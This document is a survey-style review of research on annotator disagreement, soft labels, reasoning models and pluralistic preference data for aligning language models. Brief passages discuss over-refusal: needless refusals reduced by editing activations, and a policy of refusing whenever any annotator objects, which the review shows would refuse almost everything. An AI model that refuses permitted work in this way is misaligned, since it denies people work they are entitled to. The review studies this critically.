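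Explanations brought both models' answers closer to the crowd's, and Mixtral's moved much more. But a low KL divergence again does not prove that the labels are useful. Assigning one third to each label gives a lower divergence than using the four annotators' labels, because the annotators often left out a label that someone in the crowd of 100 chose. Mixtral with explanations is closer to the crowd than Llama 3 on total variation distance, yet it produces a worse training set.

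Chen and colleagues therefore add distance correlation, which measures whether items with very different distributions in one set also have very different distributions in the other. Guessing the same distribution for every item scores zero. They say distance correlation reliably predicts how well the distributions work as training data, but that claim is too strong. Llama 3 without explanations and VariErr's annotators have almost the same distance correlation, yet training on their distributions gives F1 scores of 0.528 and 0.589.

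Explanations are expensive to collect, so Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, had language models write them. A model listed every explanation it could for each label, and the researchers kept one for each annotator who had chosen that label. With GPT-4o, KL divergence was 0.265 without explanations, 0.187 with human ones and 0.192 with generated ones. When the researchers ignored the human labels and supplied one explanation per label, the divergence was 0.252, and with Llama 3 this did worse than supplying no explanations.

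A model can replace the people who write explanations, but a few human labels are still needed to show which answers people find plausible. Those labels are more useful when combined with generated explanations. RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.607 when trained directly on MNLI's five labels per item, and 0.645 when Llama 3 first processed those labels with matching explanations. Training on ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item gave 0.653.

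### The 2025 shared task

The Learning with Disagreements competition, which had one outside entrant in 2021, drew 15 teams to its third edition. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe two tasks. In one, systems predicted the distribution of answers to each item, and in the other the answers of individual annotators. Plank was among the organisers, who provided four datasets:

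- 7,036 replies rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6
- 18,778 online exchanges in nine languages, marked as ironic or not
- 500 pairs of questions rated from −5 to 5 for how closely they paraphrase each other
- VariErr's 500 NLI items

The organisers dropped cross-entropy, the 2021 soft score, because of its counterintuitive properties. For rating scales they used Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale, so predicting 5 when people said 6 gives a smaller distance than predicting 1. For the other datasets they used Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and human probabilities. Lower is better for both.

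| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | VariErr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent distribution | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
| Random | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

Opt-ICL, by Sorensen and Choi, won both tasks overall. They first trained a large language model on more than 40 datasets with frequent annotator disagreement, then on each competition dataset. For each prediction, they filled the prompt with as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit, and they added up the predictions for individual annotators to predict the distribution. The earlier labels accounted for much of the system's success, while demographic details made a negligible difference.

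On irony, Opt-ICL had the winning score, misjudging the share of people who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for always predicting the most frequent distribution. The gains on paraphrase and VariErr are much larger, and twinhter, built on the older and smaller BERT, beat Opt-ICL on VariErr and was statistically tied with it on paraphrase. But the same four people labelled every item in each of those datasets, and the best systems also used their written explanations, which can reveal the label. The organisers acknowledge that every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict new people's answers.

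### What reasoning text changes

Many recent models write a long chain of thought before answering. This might help them reproduce human disagreement, since they often consider several readings along the way. In *Threading the Needle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) extract statements for and against each answer from these chains of thought and use them to rank the answers. But developers mostly train these models to reach a single correct answer, which could make them worse at reproducing disagreement.

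Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on the three parts of ChaosNLI (SNLI, MNLI and αNLI). They read each model's distribution from its first-token scores before and after reasoning. After reasoning, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model and human distributions was lower in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on MNLI, it fell from 0.095 to 0.077. Accuracy rose for every model on SNLI and αNLI but fell for five of the seven on MNLI, so a model could move closer to the human distribution while choosing the majority answer less often.

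To separate the effect of the text from that of the model reading it, they gave every model the reasoning of all seven, its own included, making 49 pairings per dataset. They then split the variation in the results into a part due to the reading model, a part due to the source of the text, and a remainder:

score = average + modelᵢ + textⱼ + remainder

The table gives the percentage of variance from each source after the full reasoning text. "Ranking" is the rank correlation between the model's order of the labels and people's.

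| Dataset | Accuracy: text / model | Divergence: text / model | Ranking: text / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.5 / 0.1 | 8.7 / 83.3 | 13.1 / 71.1 |
| SNLI | 98.6 / 0.2 | 22.2 / 67.7 | 3.3 / 81.7 |
| αNLI | 99.4 / 0.1 | 15.2 / 76.9 | 99.4 / 0.1 |

Because αNLI has only two options, ranking them is equivalent to accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning text determines the top answer but has little effect on how the model spreads probability across the others.

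The 99% is less remarkable given that reasoning text usually ends by stating an answer, and a model that has just read "Thus choose A" only has to repeat it. When the researchers cut the MNLI texts short, the first seven tenths of the text explained 18.4% of the variance in accuracy and the first nine tenths explained 65.2%, compared with 99.5% for the full text. The researchers offer a similar explanation but did not test it by changing how the reasoning ends.

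The 8.7% measures only how much it matters which model wrote the text. If all seven texts had reduced divergence by the same amount, the figure would have been zero, however large the reduction. Reasoning from almost any source reduced divergence in almost any reader.

A more serious problem is that linear normalisation can count a change as better alignment when softmax would count it as overconfidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores the three letters 24, 20 and 16 before reasoning, and that reasoning raises the first score to 30. Linear normalisation moves the first label from 0.40 to 0.45, which is closer to the human share of 0.82 on the item that split 82/17/1. But the probability that the model would actually choose that letter (softmax with τ = 1) rises from 0.98 to more than 0.999, which is further from the human share.

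Linear normalisation also depends on the size of the scores. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the model's real probabilities unchanged but flattens the normalised ones, so some of the variance attributed to the models may come from this effect. As a check, the researchers used softmax with τ = 10 on MNLI and got a similar result, with 77.1% of the variance attributed to the model and 13.3% to the text. Softmax is unaffected by added constants, but at τ = 10 it still flattens the distribution heavily. The ranking results are more reliable because neither method changes the order of the labels.

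### A conflicting result

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about models trained with verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics or coding. They compared DeepSeek's R1 models with models built on the same base but trained on human feedback. The tasks were hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They asked each model to state what percentage of annotators would choose a label, rather than reading first-token scores.

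The R1 models came closer to people in 18% of 50 matched comparisons on items with strong disagreement, and in 62% on randomly chosen items. The abstract's claim that this kind of reasoning degrades the modelling of disagreement therefore holds for the items with strong disagreement but not for the average item. Prompting the other models to reason step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to cause the degradation.

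The two studies' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues compare a model with itself before and after it reasons, while Ni and colleagues compare models with different training. Reasoning could help a model that has learned to depend on it, even if that training left the model worse at representing disagreement than one trained differently. The studies also differ in their tasks and in how they obtain a distribution. The choice of models explains less of the difference in results, since two of the R1 models appear in both studies. Those two learned by imitating R1's output rather than from the rewards directly, as did all but the largest R1 model that Ni and colleagues tested, so there is less evidence about reward training itself than it seems.

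Both kinds of model did poorly on the contested items. At least a third of the annotators were in the minority on each of these items, so always answering "50%" would be off by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over model sizes, the R1 models were off by 22 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and prompt, and the others by 19 to 28 when they reasoned step by step. Small models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels beat the best language models on most of the datasets.

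### First tokens and written answers

Plank's earlier work gives a reason to be careful with first-token scores. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six models 414 survey questions on public issues, ten times each, with the options in a different order each time. They compared the letter with the highest first-token probability with the answer the model then wrote. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest version of Llama 2 and 13.3% for the largest. The model often began with a word like "Sure" or refused to answer, but refusals did not account for all the mismatches.

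Models' written answers differed from their first-token answers on factual questions as well as on opinions. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, the smallest Llama 2 got 41.0% right in its written answers and 34.9% when scored by first token. *Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), found that written answers were also more stable when the researchers altered the questions, except where the two methods already agreed.

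This weakens the 2026 chain-of-thought study but doesn't refute it. The study instructed models to start with a single letter and added a cue for the answer after the reasoning. In 2024, that instruction reduced the mismatch for five of the six models. Wang and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so the size of the mismatch in newer reasoning models remains unknown. They also tested only whether the top letter matched the written answer. Even if it always did, the probabilities of the other letters might not reflect what the model would write about how people disagree.

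Ni and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the spread of human answers with a language model, which were asking it for many written answers and counting them, and asking it to state a percentage. The stated percentage was closer to the human spread in 92.5% of settings on random items and 98.3% on contested ones.

### Synthetic German public opinion

Survey researchers similarly hope that a model could stand in for respondents. Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues, including Plank, tested this in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (2024), using an open-ended question from a long-running German election survey about the most important problem facing the country. For each real respondent, they gave a model the date and the person's age, gender, region, education, vocational training and preferred party, and asked for that person's answer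 in German. A classifier sorted the generated answers into 16 topics for comparison with the survey.

For November 2019, the Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers was 0.28 for Llama 2, 0.29 for Mixtral and 0.62 for Gemma. COVID-19 appeared in 42% of Gemma's answers, although the pandemic had not yet begun. The team then ran Llama 2, a 2023 model, on ten survey waves up to December 2021. Its distance from the real answers averaged 0.24, but its answers varied less than people's, with an average entropy of 2.04 against 2.55. In spring 2020, 92.4% of Llama 2's answers were about health policy, and their entropy fell to 0.58, while the survey's was 2.02.

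Ma and colleagues say that the model represents the population less well when people's answers are more diverse, citing a correlation of −0.35 between the survey's entropy and the distance. But a negative correlation means that the distance tended to be smaller when answers were more diverse, which is the opposite of their claim. With only ten waves, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

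Including all six personal details in the prompt reduced the distance by 0.15 compared with mentioning only German citizenship. Giving just one detail encouraged stereotypes. The association between region and answer, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.06 in the survey but 0.42 when region was the only detail in the prompt. With all six details it was 0.15, still more than twice the survey figure.

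Given how varied their answers were, Llama 2 matched supporters of the Greens and the Left better than expected, and supporters of the right-wing AfD worse than expected. It also did less well for older people, East Germans, and people with no school qualification or only a basic one. The AfD result may be partly due to topic, since the model mentioned migration and security less often than respondents did.

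## Disagreement in the preference data used to align language models, 2024 to 2026

Human judgments also shape how language models behave, because developers train the models on preference data. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, but the standard method gives each answer only one score.

### How votes become a reward

Developers first train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a number, the reward r. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two rewards into the probability P that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

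P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

Suppose six of ten people prefer A. If the reward model learns from all ten votes, its loss on this pair is

loss = −6 · ln P − 4 · ln(1 − P)

This loss is lowest at P = 0.6, where the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If developers keep only the majority label, the loss is −ln P, which keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice, the other examples and the length of training limit the gap.

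Training on every vote solves only part of the problem, because a single score per answer can't distinguish a divided group from one with a weak shared preference. Six people who would always choose A and four who would always choose B produce a score gap of 0.41, but so do ten people who each have a 60% chance of choosing A. If a model always writes A, four people in the first group get the answer they like less every time, while nobody in the second group would mind much.

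Even a small gap in reward can have a large effect when developers train the language model to earn high rewards. Many methods penalise the model, with a weight β, for moving away from its original behaviour. Under that penalty, the optimal model multiplies the original odds of writing A rather than B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). If the original odds are even and β = 0.1, a gap of 0.41 produces odds of about 58 to 1, so the model would almost never write the answer that four in ten people prefer.

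### How often people disagree about answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators disagree about which of two answers is better. They used the individual judgments behind two datasets whose makers had released only merged labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the answers in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness, from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

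To find out why, they read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, format in 20% and 32%, and errors in 14% and 24%. Unclear requests played a part in about a fifth of each sample.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotation error. That is plausible, but their categories don't test it directly. "Errors" here means hallucinations and other faults in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. No category covers annotators who misread the request or clicked the wrong button. If someone chose carelessly between a long answer and a short one, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length. Unlike the annotators for VariErr, these annotators were not asked to check their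 own choices.

The team then trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B and tested whether the gap between a pair's two rewards was smaller when people disagreed. The "contested" columns give the chance that a model ranks a strongly contested pair as more contested than a pair on which people agree, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy is the share of human choices that the model predicts correctly.

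| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref contested | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, merged labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The standard models did slightly worse than guessing, and two much larger public reward models also did worse than guessing (0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref). Training on every label didn't help, although the worked case above suggests it should. This is probably because the test pairs were new, so a model had to predict from the text alone which ones would divide people. Training on every label did make the MultiPref model less confident, but it did so even on pairs where people agreed. On those pairs, the model's average probability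 for the preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

The mean-and-variance model was the team's own proposal. It treats each reward as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the difference between two rewards has

mean = μ_A − μ_B  and  variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ allows for similar answers getting similar reactions. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. Suppose the mean difference is zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If it is 2, the model predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, divided equally between A and B. This separates indifference from two firm camps, which a single score can't do. But a success rate of about 60% at ranking contested pairs is too low to rely on when deciding which pairs need more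 annotators.

Developers also use language models as judges to compare different models' answers. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner about as often on diverging MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as on pairs with high agreement (73.1%). When people disagreed over whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. A developer whose model refused in contested cases would therefore lose points. Xinpeng Wang, Plank and others have worked on the opposite problem, needless refusals, which they reduced with little loss of safety by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations.

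### Variation as an end in itself

Plank's own argument about preference data appears in a position paper that reports no new experiment, *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2026). According to the paper, researchers first discarded human label variation as noise and later used it as a signal to improve their models. Xu and Plank argue that researchers should now treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself, because it embodies the plurality of human values.

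The change matters when keeping variation brings no measurable benefit, because a developer who values it only as a signal then has no reason to keep it. The gains from soft labels have often been small. But Xu and colleagues argue mostly from consequences, such as fairer representation, safer systems and accountability. They also suggest using a language model as a mediator to help groups find common ground, which could reduce the variation they want to preserve.

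Zhang and colleagues' results create another difficulty, because much of the disagreement they found was about length and format. A preference for short answers is worth respecting, but a setting could satisfy it, and calling it a human value is a stretch. A more defensible claim is that people are entitled to have their views counted. On that view, variation matters because it shows what people think, and nothing is lost if they freely come to agree.

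In their argument about safety, Xu and colleagues adopt a 2023 framework by Laura Weidinger and others for evaluating AI systems at three levels: what the model can do in isolation, what happens when people use it, and its effects on society, such as political polarisation or changes in public trust. Whether an answer does harm often depends on who reads it and where, so a narrow group of raters may overlook harm to others. This is a good reason to recruit varied raters, though it doesn't show that every disagreement among them is worth keeping. The paper does not discuss catastrophic risk or regulation.

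In LMU's *Language technologies for digital inclusion* (2023), Plank said that computers currently work with "just one opinion or answer" and called for technology that covers more of the world's languages. Plank also described the interaction between humans and machines as "a big challenge" and said that people solve problems much better together with machines. In LMU's *AI language models* (2023), Plank said that AI-generated content was becoming harder to tell from human writing, although inconsistencies and hallucinations can still give it away.

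### Four proposals, and what they cost

Xu and colleagues make four recommendations for preference data:

- recruit annotators who reflect the population the model will serve
- release each annotator's preferences, as Plank's 2022 paper recommended for labels
- combine several kinds of feedback, such as ratings, comparisons and written answers
- where only one decision is possible, record the dissenting views beside it

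They acknowledge that pluralism costs more but don't estimate how much. On a fixed budget, collecting five votes per pair instead of one leaves money for only a fifth as many pairs. Cost is a much weaker objection to releasing votes that a project already has, because that costs far less. The first release of HelpSteer2 included only the average of several ratings for each answer, and an update added the individual ratings.

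Some evidence supports collecting ratings as well as comparisons. On HelpSteer2, the reward model that learned the distribution of ratings was the best at identifying contested pairs, though its accuracy was slightly lower. Xu and colleagues also want annotators to be able to declare a tie, which they argue is informative because two answers may be equally good or impossible to compare.

### What demographics can and can't predict

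Xu and colleagues borrow methods from survey research to balance the annotator pool. A project can set quotas for each group, or correct an unbalanced pool afterwards by weighting. If a group makes up 30% of the population but 10% of the annotators, each vote from that group counts three times. This assumes that people's judgments are related to the groups they belong to.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested how much annotators' demographic groups help predict their ratings, using 111,780 toxicity judgments from 5,002 annotators in the United States. Their baseline network had a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version added layers shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation, and a third assigned annotators to those groups at random. For women's ratings, the average F1 score was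 62.23 for the baseline, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. For men's ratings, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. No difference was significant for any group, and the random groups often had the highest average.

The network already had each annotator's past ratings, so the study shows only that demographics add little to those ratings. Demographics might still help when no past ratings are available. Orlikowski and others later repeated the test with large language models in *Beyond Demographics* (2025). Fine-tuning with gender, age, race and education brought no significant improvement, while fine-tuning with a person's own annotations helped by a relatively large margin.

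Groups can still differ on average. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, but agreement on toxicity within each gender was low (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38). Quotas and weights can correct an average that leaves out women, but one woman's ratings can't represent those of all women.

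### Learning one annotator's answers

If a person's own record is the best guide, a model could learn from that record instead. Chen, Hong and colleagues, including Plank, tried this in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), using VariErr and the paraphrase dataset from the 2025 shared task. Neither dataset contains preferences between chatbot answers, but both include explanations from all four annotators.

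The team first checked whether the annotators had recognisable habits. They turned each label and explanation into a list of numbers, removed the part that overlapped with the item's own text, and trained a classifier to identify which of the four people had written it. On VariErr's human-written annotations, the classifier was right 57.3% of the time from a single annotation and 96.4% from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing.

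For the imitations, they fine-tuned a separate copy of a small language model's add-on weights for each annotator, then continued with a method they call cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO). It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each item, the preferred answer z⁺ is the target annotator's and the rejected answer z⁻ is someone else's:

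R(z) = ln π(z) − ln π_ref(z)

loss = −ln σ(β · [R(z⁺) − R(z⁻)])

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, π_ref is the same probability before CAPO, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Both values of R start at zero, so the loss starts at ln 2, about 0.69. It falls as the target's answer becomes more likely relative to the other person's. The rejected answer is a valid answer from someone else, whereas in ordinary preference training it is supposed to be worse. To make the model learn more than which label a person favours, the researchers paired VariErr answers only when their labels were identical, and paraphrase answers only when their scores differed by at most one point.

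The table compares CAPO with fine-tuning alone. "Same answer" is how often the model gave the target annotator's exact label or score. "Recognised" is how often another language model, shown the four human answers to the item, picked the target annotator's as the most similar to the model's answer.

| Model and dataset | Same answer, fine-tuning | Same answer, CAPO | Recognised, fine-tuning | Recognised, CAPO |
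|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, VariErr | 63.8% | 62.7% | 30.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.2, VariErr | 51.2% | 51.2% | 28.2% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3, paraphrase | 45.0% | 45.5% | 51.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.2, paraphrase | 45.0% | 46.0% | 51.2% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over prompting came from ordinary fine-tuning. CAPO added 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points to recognition and almost nothing to the match in labels. On VariErr, recognition was still not far above the 25% expected by chance. Two people who compared 50 VariErr outputs also ranked CAPO first, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

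Chen and colleagues note that the method needs hundreds of annotations and a separate set of weights for each person it imitates. It may also exaggerate people's habits, and the researchers warn against using it without consent. Their recognition result also matters for Xu and colleagues' second proposal, because removing names from annotator-level data may not keep people anonymous if the data include written explanations. However, picking one person out of four is much easier than picking one out of thousands.

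### What happens when training keeps the disagreement

Ali and colleagues tested more directly how keeping disagreement in the ratings affects a chatbot. An average of about three people had rated each of 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed on 85% of the answers. The researchers used DPO to fine-tune seven models on five versions of the toxicity ratings, then had GPT-4o-mini score the models' outputs.

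| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers with full agreement | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. But the table shows that averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it merges them into one label, as majority voting does. Most of the advantage over majority voting therefore doesn't depend on preserving individual views. An average still reflects a strong minority opinion, which a majority vote ignores. The amount of data may also explain part of the pattern, since only about 15% of the answers had full agreement.

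They found a clearer trade-off between low toxicity and emotional awareness. Training for low toxicity alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.243. Training for both lowered it by only 0.159 and didn't significantly improve emotional awareness over the toxicity-only model. The choice of raters mattered less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. But GPT-4o-mini scored all the models by the same standard, so the experiment doesn't show whether women or men found the resulting answers better.

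### Measuring whether a model is pluralistic

Xu and colleagues suggest two measures for future work. Pluralism fidelity compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers, using the kinds of distance that researchers already use for soft labels. Minority regret is how much worse a model serves a minority group than the best model for that group would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example that shows why the first measure isn't enough. Two groups of equal size answer a question, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Minority regret could reveal this failure, but someone must first choose which groups to measure, and the demographic studies show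 that the usual categories may capture little.

Wu and Bodhwani's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, separates three aims that researchers often conflate as pluralistic alignment. A model might present the range of views that people hold, follow a particular perspective on request, or give each answer as often as a population does. Success at one doesn't establish success at another. A model that changes its answers when told to speak for a group may just be repeating stereotypes, and a model that imitates one annotator well, as CAPO is designed to do, provides little information about a population.

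Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 specified both an aim and a group of real people whose judgments would define success. The other 41 include work in neighbouring fields, so not all of them should be counted as failed claims. But none of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or demographic group, which is close to what Xu and colleagues want pluralism to achieve.

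### When one rule has to apply

Some decisions can't accommodate every view, such as whether a model explains how to do something dangerous or refuses. For these cases Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority and publish the dissenting opinions with it. An AI system could likewise make one decision and record the arguments against it, so that others can challenge the decision later.

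This preserves the disagreement but doesn't settle whose judgment the model should follow. One possible policy Zhang and colleagues mention is to refuse whenever any user thinks the model should. The effect of that policy depends heavily on how many people a developer asks. If each person independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a request, at least one of four annotators will object 19% of the time, and at least one of 100 will object more than 99% of the time. Majority voting, by contrast, can dismiss a warning from the few people who recognise a danger.

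The severity of the possible harm seems a better guide to when a developer should impose a fixed rule than the number of objections. A developer can leave tone and length to users while enforcing a fixed rule on weapons. Annotators applying that rule would be doing what Röttger and colleagues described as prescriptive annotation. Xu and colleagues offer no criterion for deciding when to use a fixed rule. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that a developer who has found out what people think must still choose what the system should do about it. Better preference data can show a developer who would object to a rule and why, but the developer still has to justify overruling them.
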